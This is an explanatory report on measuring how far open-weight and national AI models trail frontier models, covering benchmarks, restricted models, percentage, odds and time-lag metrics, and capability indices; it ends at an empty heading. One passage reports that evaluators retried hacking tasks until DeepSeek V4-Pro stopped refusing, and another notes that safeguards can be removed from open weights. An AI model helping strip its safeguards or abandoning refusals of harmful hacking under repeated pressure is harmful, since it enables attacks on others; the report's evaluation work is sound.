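# Measuring how far open and national AI models are behind the frontier

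## What is being compared, and why it matters

The "gap to the frontier" is the difference in measured ability between an AI model and the best model that exists at the same date. People state it as a time ("four months behind"), as a share of the leader's score ("95 per cent") or as a number of points on some scale. Most of the models compared are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and other data and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most comparisons are about open-weight models, which anyone can download, or national models, which a state has backed so that the country has its own.

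Estimates of the gap vary a good deal, even when they come from one source. The *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research institute, lists the institute's estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Across many kinds of test, the lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly it was about seven months in September 2026, and on hacking it was six to seven months in October 2026. These estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the gap doubled in a year, though some of the change may be real.

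### Open, closed and national models

A language model consists largely of its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers (trillions in the largest models) that training adjusts. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify it. The weights of a closed model are kept private, so people can use it only through a service that the developer or a licensed host runs.

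Publishing a model's weights has consequences that nobody can reverse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes the benefits and the risks. Users of an open-weight model can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, and rely on it staying the same, because no provider can alter or withdraw it. For the same reason, the developer can no longer watch for misuse or ban a user. Anyone with the weights can also remove many of the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests.

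"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A model that is free to download may also be too large to run at home. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 5.6 terabytes, and about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site ITHome.

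The same model shows that it can be unclear whether a model counts as open-weight. Moonshot announced it on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which announced the model, already called it open-weight, while the *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, listed it as proprietary. The measured gap depended heavily on the label. In a ranking published on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the leading closed model 58 points and K3.1 Pro 46, so the best open-weight model was 12 points behind if K3.1 Pro counted. Among models whose weights people could already download, the best scored 32, which is 26 points behind. That larger gap was out of date eight days later, when Moonshot released the weights.

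National models can be open or closed. A Swiss public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and, by Mozilla's account, released its weights, data and training code. Another state might reasonably keep its model closed, for instance to control who uses it. A model's country of origin doesn't determine whether it is open or whether it is a national model. The data that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate include closed Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) and open-weight American ones (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google DeepMind's Gemma 4). "Open versus closed" is therefore a poor stand-in for "China versus the United States", although people often use it that way. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai built them as commercial products, and being Chinese does not by itself make a model national in the sense used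 here.

### How a test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In the simplest kind, the score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. HLE-Diamond, one of the tests in Artificial Analysis' ranking, has 1,000 hard questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. Other benchmarks test models on practical work. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects, and each attempt is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero, so a model that usually gets almost everything right can score far below one that is only slightly better.

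For tasks like these the model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Artificial Analysis runs every FrontierCode task three times in its own scaffold. The tester also has to decide how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may write while working. In its tests of specific hacking skills, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and five attempts at each of 70 tasks, and reported the average success rate. The score also depends on how attempts are combined. A model that solves a task once in five tries scores 20 per cent on it by AISI's rule, but would score 100 per cent if any success counted.

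These settings can change a score by more than the gap the test is meant to measure. Many models have an effort setting, which governs how long they reason before answering. In the October ranking, Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost about a tenth as much per task. At low effort, the leading closed model scored below K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. Rankings usually use maximum effort, which is slow and expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, on a newer Anthropic model, lists an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task.

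Even a carefully run test can mislead, and three problems come up again and again.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that has read a web page with the solution to a puzzle can repeat the solution without being able to solve puzzles of that kind. The usual remedy is a private benchmark, whose questions stay unpublished; since October 2026, private questions or withheld answers have accounted for 60 per cent of Artificial Analysis' index. Contamination need not affect all models equally. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed ones do, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. (Tuning to a test is possible without ever seeing its answers, so this is a wider problem than contamination proper.)

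A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum, so that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, became saturated, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the index in September. A partly saturated test also makes the gap between a trailing model and the leader look smaller. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but seven frontier models solved 30 of them on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis scores only the other 40. On those, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 72 per cent and K3.1 Pro got 45 per cent, which is 63 per cent of the leader's score. If the 30 easy questions were included and both models solved them all, the scores would be 84 and 69 per cent, and K3.1 Pro would be at 82 per cent of the leader's score with no change in what either model can do.

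Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied. They did little more than that, and they say their results probably slightly understate what the open-weight models can do.

### Three meanings of "the frontier"

The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date, and it advances over time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By 3 December, 29 days after K3.1 Pro's release, the closed model's result was 93 days old, although K3.1 Pro was no worse than before.

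"Any model" is also ambiguous. It can mean any model the public can use, any model someone outside the developer can use, or any model at all.

On the subjects where the stakes are highest, the best public model may be much less capable than the best restricted one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when the company launched the first public model of this class in June, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions on some sensitive topics in its place. A hacking test of the public product could therefore partly measure the older model.

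The restricted frontier is also earlier than the public one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic first gave a model of this class, Mythos Preview, to a handful of organisations less than three months before the public version appeared. Raschka found that on 3 December Amazon's open-weight model Ergo had a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days (roughly six months) earlier. If Mythos Preview already performed at that level in April, which it may not have, Ergo's lag behind the restricted frontier would be nearer eight months.

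However, a leap at the restricted frontier does not always show up in a time lag. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview to be around seven months ahead of the trend on an index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Adding the model to the comparison immediately widens the gap in points but leaves the time lag of weaker models unchanged, because that lag depends on when the frontier passed their level, which happened before the leap. The lag would grow only later, if open-weight models took unusually long to match Mythos Preview.

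Developers also have models that nobody else can use. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, gives an example from August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 while holding back, for months to come, a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition. Indices leave such models out because they have few or no public scores, and Epoch AI says that its estimate of the gap may be too small as a result. That seems right for the gap between released open-weight models and the best model in existence. It is less clear for the gap between developers, because companies that publish weights also have unreleased models.

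Access can also depend on where the user is. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records that US export controls led Anthropic to pull Fable and the restricted Mythos in 2026. Fable has since returned to general availability, but for a while the best model Europeans could use was not the one that charts showed as the best public model.

### Who uses the comparison

Security agencies want to know how long defenders have to prepare. AISI treats the gap as the time in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. Its estimate for hacking in July 2026 was four to seven months. For this purpose, the gap should be measured from when defenders first get the ability, usually through restricted frontier models. Tests should cover dangerous tasks rather than general knowledge, and they should use strong elicitation,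 since a determined attacker will put in the effort. An average over many subjects is close to useless here, because a single open-weight model that can carry out a serious attack is enough to end the defenders' preparation time, even if it is weak in other subjects.

Ministries want to know whether public money has worked. South Korea, for example, has set its national programme a target of 95 per cent of the performance of leading models. Such a target needs to specify the models used for comparison, a fixed list of tests and a date. Otherwise, a programme can improve every year and still miss the target because the frontier moved faster. There is a good case for also comparing the programme's model with the best open-weight model the country could have downloaded for free, since public money should produce something better than that. Even this comparison leaves out some reasons for building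 a model. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and distance from the frontier is a poor measure of whether that was worthwhile. Another reason is security of supply, which the episode with export controls makes easier to understand.

Buyers care about how well a model does their own tasks and what that costs. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader at 60 per cent of the price, and argued that either kind would do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. But the task lengths in that comparison are ones at which a model succeeds about half the time, which many buyers would find too low. Buyers have no use for unreleased models, so they need a comparison of released ones at equal cost, in the scaffold they will use. The same numbers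 matter to investors. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discusses the fear that cheap open-weight models which are good enough will destroy the closed developers' profit margins.

Finally, governments argue about which country leads, and it is easiest to pick a convenient measure in that debate. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. SecureWorld's *Alert*, an article in the security trade press, reported that it performed in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, and presented this as the outcome US export controls existed to prevent. AISI tested the same model on a much wider set of hacking tasks and found it comparable to Claude models from the previous November and February, all of them older than Mythos Preview. Both results can be true, because finding a flaw is only one part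 of an attack. Near-parity on that part is weak evidence of parity in hacking, let alone in AI generally. Deciding which country leads requires comparing the best models each country's developers have, released or not, and the public evidence is thinnest for that comparison.

### The state of play in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the leading publicly available closed model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 65 points on Artificial Analysis' main index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59), according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The order depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). Among open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads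 overall, and Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, leads the American ones. Raschka gives scores of 368 for Fable 5.2, 337 for K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo on the scale Artificial Analysis uses to track progress over time. In the latest comparison on hacking, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in October, before K3.1 Pro's weights were released. On Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on real users' working sessions, K3.1 Pro was first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall in early November.

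## Percentages, odds and months behind

People usually state a gap as a ratio of scores, a difference in points, a ratio of error rates, a ratio of odds, or a length of time. All of these can correctly describe the same results and still leave very different impressions.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a good set of scores on 1 May. It covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day apart in late April, on nine benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking puzzles. SWE-Bench Verified uses real faults in open-source software, and PortBench has small programs that the model must rewrite in another programming language. FrontierScience and GPQA Diamond contain science questions, ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and the other three contain competition mathematics problems.

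| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Relative score | Difference in points | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 45% | 39 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 91% | 7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 78% | 56% | 34 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 94% | 5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
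| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 96% | 94% | 6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 79% | 58% | 33 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 3 | undefined | undefined |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 3 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

V4 Pro's 32 per cent on the hacking puzzles is partly an estimate, because CAISI had results for only some of the puzzles and inferred the rest statistically.

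### Relative scores

Let s be the trailing model's score and c the comparator's, both written as fractions between 0 and 1. Then:

relative score = s / c

When there is more than one test, the percentage depends on how the scores are averaged. V4 Pro's nine scores add up to 649 and GPT-5.5's to 779, which puts V4 Pro at 83 per cent of GPT-5.5. Averaging the ratios from each test instead gives 81 per cent. Three of the nine tests are in mathematics, where the average ratio is 98 per cent, so mathematics makes up a third of that overall average. CAISI weights its five domains equally in its own analysis, and averaging the ratios that way gives 74 per cent.

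All of these figures are correct. The ratio of totals is higher than the average of the ratios because it gives more weight to the tests on which GPT-5.5 scored highest, and V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 on most of those. V4 Pro would meet a 95 per cent target, like South Korea's, in mathematics but would miss it by more than ten points on any of the three averages.

An average of ratios also depends on which model's score is the denominator. GPT-5.5's score is on average 133 per cent of V4 Pro's. Inverting that figure puts V4 Pro at 75 per cent of GPT-5.5, but the direct calculation from the same eighteen numbers gave 81 per cent. The ratio of totals doesn't have this problem, which is a modest reason to prefer it.

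The choice of comparison model can matter more than any of this. CAISI also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about three months old. V4 Pro's total score was 94 per cent of Opus 4.6's, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests.

A relative score is meaningful only if a score of zero means that the model can do none of what the test measures. Multiple-choice tests don't meet this condition. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so a model that knew no science could score about 25 per cent by guessing, which is 26 per cent of GPT-5.5's score. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers V4 Pro's relative score from 94 to 92 per cent. The correction would be much larger for a weak model.

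A PortBench score is the share of hidden checks that the rewritten program passes, so 44 per cent does not mean that 44 per cent of the programs work. To a user who needs a finished program, one that passes half the checks may be worth much less than half as much as one that passes them all.

### Points and errors

The simplest alternative is to subtract:

difference = c − s

V4 Pro is 14 points behind on average over the nine tests, or 20 points if the five domains count equally. A difference doesn't need a true zero, because guessing adds roughly the same to both scores, but it must be larger than the noise. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, gives most of the same scores to one decimal place with standard errors. On FrontierScience, V4 Pro scored 73.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0, each with a standard error of about 3. If the two errors are independent, the difference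 of 5.5 points has a standard error of about 4, so it could easily be chance. The 34-point difference on PortBench has a standard error of about 6, so it is unlikely to be chance.

Equal differences can also mean different things at different heights. Going from 74 to 79 per cent removes about a fifth of a model's errors. Going from 96 to 99 per cent is a smaller step in points, but it removes three quarters of them. To capture this, one can compare the errors directly:

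error ratio = (1 − s) / (1 − c)

V4 Pro's relative score on SMT 2025 is 97 per cent, but it makes four times as many errors as GPT-5.5. Whether that matters depends on the use. For someone who checks every answer, 96 and 99 per cent are nearly the same. But if a job needs twenty correct answers in a row and errors are independent, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time finishes 82 per cent of jobs, while one that is right 96 per cent of the time finishes 44 per cent.

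The error ratio is least reliable near the top of the scale, where it is most interesting. The more precise scores on SMT are 95.7 and 98.7, so the error rates are 4.3 and 1.3 per cent and the ratio is 3.3 rather than four. The test has only 58 problems, and a rough calculation from the standard errors gives a range from no difference to about eleven times as many errors. On OTIS-AIME, GPT-5.5 made no errors, so the ratio is undefined. The model would presumably get some problems of this kind wrong, but a set of 30 is too small to show it.

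Mistakes in the test itself can also greatly distort the ratio of error rates. On GPQA Diamond the error rates are 10 and 4 per cent, a ratio of 2.5. If 3 per cent of the questions had a wrong official answer, and both models lost those points, the genuine error rates would be 7 and 1 per cent, a ratio of 7. On PUMaC both models scored 96.4 per cent, which matches two wrong answers out of 55. The scores would be the same whether two of the problems are very hard or two of the answers in the key are wrong.

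### Odds

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The comparison between two models is then:

odds ratio = [c / (1 − c)] / [s / (1 − s)]

The odds ratio equals the error ratio divided by the relative score. It nearly equals the error ratio near the top of a test, where the relative score is close to 1. It is close to the comparator's score divided by the trailing model's score near the bottom, where both models fail most tasks. The difference in log-odds is the logarithm of the odds ratio, and many capability indices use it because logarithms turn ratios into distances that can be added.

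There is also a more substantial reason. CAISI assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Equivalently, the log-odds of success are θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels, so the difference in their log-odds equals the difference in their abilities. If the assumption is right, one number describes the gap on both easy and hard tasks.

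CAISI estimates each model's ability from all the results together, on a scale where 400 points are a tenfold change in the odds of success. (The May publication rounds this to a threefold change for every 200 points.) CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of success (10^(460/400)). Each estimate has a margin of 28 points either way, so the plausible range is roughly 11 to 18 times.

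Fourteen times the odds does not mean fourteen times as many tasks solved. What it does mean depends on how hard the task is:

| GPT-5.5 succeeds | V4 Pro succeeds | Relative score | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 99% | 14 |
| 99% | 88% | 88% | 12 |
| 90% | 39% | 43% | 6 |
| 50% | 7% | 13% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.8% | 8% | 1.1 |

On a very easy task the two models look equal. When GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro solves it about 7 per cent of the time. The difference is largest, at 58 percentage points, when GPT-5.5 succeeds 79 per cent of the time and V4 Pro 21 per cent, and it shrinks towards zero as tasks get easier or harder. The choice of difficulty alone can therefore put V4 Pro anywhere between 8 and 99 per cent of GPT-5.5's success rate. I would not call any one row the true gap. The relevant row for a buyer is the one that matches the difficulty of the work.

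The largest finite odds ratio from any individual test is 5.2, on the hacking puzzles, which is far below 14. This is partly because averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty shrinks an odds ratio. Suppose a test has two tasks, and GPT-5.5 solves one 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent of the time. With a fourteenth of the odds on each, V4 Pro would solve them 57 and 0.4 per cent of the time. The average scores would be 50 and 29 per cent, which gives an odds ratio of only 2.5. Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard tasks, so the odds ratios in the first table probably understate the gap on a typical task.

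The other part of the explanation is that the method estimates a single ability for each system, so it produces one overall gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, even though V4 Pro is close in mathematics and far behind in hacking. "Fourteen times the odds" is therefore a summary across domains, and applying it to a particular domain would be risky.

### Scales without a zero

Expressing one model's ability score as a percentage of another's is meaningless, because CAISI could add 1,000 to every score without changing any prediction. V4 Pro's score of 800 is 63 per cent of GPT-5.5's 1260, but adding 1,000 to both would make it 80 per cent.

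Temperature has the same problem. *Measurement Scales* gives the example that 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the point at which water freezes. In Fahrenheit, these temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. According to *On Measurement Scales*, one may multiply all the values on an interval scale by a positive number and add any constant, and equal intervals stay equal. Ratios stay the same only if the constant is zero, so they are meaningful only on a scale with a natural zero.

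The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, is an interval scale in this sense. Epoch AI describes the scale as arbitrary and set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A rise from 100 to 110 is meant to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The scores have no upper limit and mean nothing in isolation.

In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GPT-5.5 has 158 points. GPT-5 has 150, or 95 per cent of GPT-5.5's score, although OpenAI released the two models more than eight months apart. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 has 126 points, or 80 per cent. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, GPT-5 would be at 86 per cent and GPT-4 at 45 per cent on the same evidence.

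A few per cent on this index can be a large difference in ability. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation group. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. If that relationship still holds, the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 mean that GPT-5.5 can handle tasks about three times as long. Later in 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5's score is 90 per cent of that, but by the same rule GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks about nine times as long. The rule is rough and may well have stopped working by then, but even if the tasks were only four times as long, "90 per cent" would be a poor description of the gap.

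Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes this mistake with ratings from the Arena leaderboard. Arena has no fixed test. People choose between two models' answers, and their votes produce ratings like those in chess. In March 2026 the best closed model had 1,503 points and the best open-weight model 1,454. The report gives this 49-point lead as 3.4 per cent in one place and 3.3 per cent in another, apparently because it divides once by the lower score and once by the higher. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the same lead would be about 11 per cent. On the usual chess-style scale, a 49-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 57 per cent of the time, leaving ties aside. That is a small lead, so the report's description of a close race is reasonable.

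Two indices from Artificial Analysis give very different percentages for the same pair of models. On its main index, a weighted average of test results, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, which puts K3.1 Pro at about 71 per cent of Fable 5.2's score. (The firm revised the index slightly in between.) On its Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate from item response theory, the two models have 337 and 368 points, which puts K3.1 Pro at 92 per cent. Somebody who wanted K3.1 Pro to look close to the frontier could quote the second figure, correctly calculated from a reputable source, and it would still mean nothing. Reports of scores like these should give the difference in points and explain what a point is worth.

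### Lags that look back and lags that look forward

A time lag avoids the problem of scales altogether, because it uses scores only to decide which of two models is better. The backward-looking lag answers the question of when the frontier was at this model's level:

backward-looking lag = today's date − first date on which the frontier reached the model's score

The 64 and 93 days that Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro are lags of this kind, measured on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 first reached K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September 2026, 64 days before the weights came out and 93 days before 3 December. The starting date is fixed, so the lag grows by one day every day, whatever closed models come out.

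A lag therefore needs a date. A model's lag is smallest on its release day, provided its score and the comparators' scores stay the same. According to Raschka, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on release day, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. The lag of the best open-weight model follows a saw-tooth pattern, climbing steadily until a better open-weight model comes out and then dropping. If nobody improves on K3.1 Pro until the end of January 2027, its lag will by then be 152 days. A tracker that records lags on release day would enter 64 days for that period, while one that averages over all the days would enter about 108. Both methods are valid, but their figures are not comparable with each other.

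The lag also depends on the choice of release date. Counted from Moonshot's announcement on 23 October, K3.1 Pro was only 52 days behind. That date is better for measuring how far Moonshot is behind Anthropic, but the later date seems right for open-weight models, since nobody could download the model before then.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as reaching a level. The frontier moves in jumps, so a new model usually scores between two older ones. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is above GPT-5, from August 2025, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which scored 153.5. K2.6 was five months behind if the gap is measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which had already passed its level, and more than eight months behind if it is measured from GPT-5, which K2.6 had overtaken.

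Uncertainty in the scores makes this worse. For its early 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the simulated repetitions of the analysis, which produced the average lag of four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the frontier's, the average rose to six months. The 5 per cent rule can count a model as having caught up even when it is probably still behind, so six months seems to me the more natural reading of "has caught up".

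CAISI instead fits a straight line through the successive leading American models and another through the Chinese ones, then measures the distance between the lines. This smooths out the jumps but assumes steady progress, and every new leading model shifts the whole line, even for earlier dates. By this method, CAISI found that the best Chinese models tend to be about eight months behind the best American ones. The direct comparison gives a similar result in this case, since V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

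Many of the people who use these figures really want a different number, the forward-looking lag:

forward-looking lag = first date on which another model reaches today's frontier − today's date

The forward-looking lag is the preparation time that security agencies care about. It can't be measured for today's frontier until the models behind catch up, and it then equals the backward-looking lag measured on the date they do. A score of 337 first appeared in a public closed model on 1 September and in an open-weight model on 4 November, so the forward-looking lag for that score on 1 September was 64 days. On 3 December the frontier stood at 368 and no open-weight model had reached it, so the lag for that score was still growing. An average of completed lags leaves out the unfinished ones, which may turn out to be the longest.

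Any forecast depends heavily on the assumed pace of improvement. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 31 points below the frontier. The frontier had passed 323 points on 9 June and 337 on 1 September, a gain of 14 points in 84 days. If open-weight models improve at that pace, they will need about six months to gain 31 points. From 1 September to 3 December, the frontier rose from at least 337 points to 368, a gain of up to 31 points in 93 days. At that faster pace, they would need three months. These are crude calculations from a handful of releases, and open-weight developers might match neither pace.

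The past is an even weaker guide when the leaders suddenly pull ahead. AISI warned about this when it gave its own estimate for hacking. The open-weight models it tested had caught up with closed models from before the large jumps of April 2026, but this did not predict whether later open-weight models would match those jumps. Reading "four to seven months behind" as "four to seven months left" assumes that later open-weight models will match them at the usual speed.

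## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Measuring a lag in months requires a score that can rank models released years apart. No single benchmark provides one for long, because early models all score near zero on hard tests and later models soon score near the maximum on easy ones. Capability indices avoid this problem by combining many tests into one number, but their methods differ considerably, which affects how large the gap looks.

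### Putting different tests on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. It comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model, in which the chance of success is the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is ability minus difficulty.

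A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The success rate is 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 88 per cent when it is two units higher. Statisticians cannot observe ability or difficulty directly, so they look for the values that best explain a table of results, which often has many gaps.

A small example shows how this links models that took different tests. Suppose an old model scored 50 per cent on an easy test, a new model scored 50 per cent on a hard test, and neither took the other's test. These results alone don't show which model is better. But suppose a third model took both tests, scoring 80 per cent on the easy one and 20 per cent on the hard one. Its odds of success were 4 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 4 on the hard one, a sixteenfold difference, so the hard test is 2.8 units harder on the logistic scale. Because the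 old and new models each scored 50 per cent, each one's ability equals the difficulty of the test it took, and the new model is therefore 2.8 units ahead. Its predicted score on the easy test is 94 per cent.

The comparison depends entirely on the third model. If it had scored 30 per cent on the hard test, perhaps because its developer had trained it on similar questions, the new model's lead over the old one would shrink to 2.2 units, even though neither had changed. When many models link the tests, such quirks tend to cancel out, unless a whole group of models shares them.

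### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks rather than individual questions. The paper came from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work, and its method became the basis of the ECI. The equation is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The new term, α_b, is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one task can probably do most of the others. If every slope is fixed at 1, the equation reduces to the one-parameter model.

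A benchmark's slope strongly affects how large the gap between two models looks on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. Under the equation, a model 4 points below that difficulty and a model 4 points above it would score about 30 and 70 per cent on ARC-AGI, but about 42 and 58 per cent on WeirdML.

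For the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a full table. They used only these scores and did not estimate the missing ones. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then had a computer adjust all the numbers to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. They dropped any model with three or fewer scores, since such a model does little to link the benchmarks.

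Many sets of numbers fit the data equally well, because one can add a constant to all capabilities and difficulties, or double them all and halve the slopes, without changing any prediction. Ho and colleagues settled this by giving WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. (The ECI fixes the scores of two models instead, which is where its 130 and 150 come from.)

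Unlike standard IRT, the method uses each benchmark's average score rather than the results on its individual questions. This let Ho and colleagues include far more benchmarks, since many publish only averages. But it also makes each benchmark's influence somewhat arbitrary. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the underlying answers would be the same.

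To check the method, Ho and colleagues refitted it 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out. The median estimate of the frontier's rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95 per cent of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that goes flat at 0 and 100 per cent, which fitted the data about equally well. This result is more reassuring about the ranking than about the scale, because if the data can't be used to determine the shape of the curve, it is partly an assumption that a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

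The most persuasive check uses data from outside the index. The capability scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 75 per cent for GPQA Diamond alone. Among the eighteen individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 62 per cent. METR's tasks are mostly about software, though, so this doesn't show that the index would predict performance equally well in fields such as law or biology.

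In November 2026 Epoch AI began fitting the equation with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The published score is the average of that range, and the stated interval has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99 per cent that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Also in November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra on 169.

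### What the index shows about open-weight models

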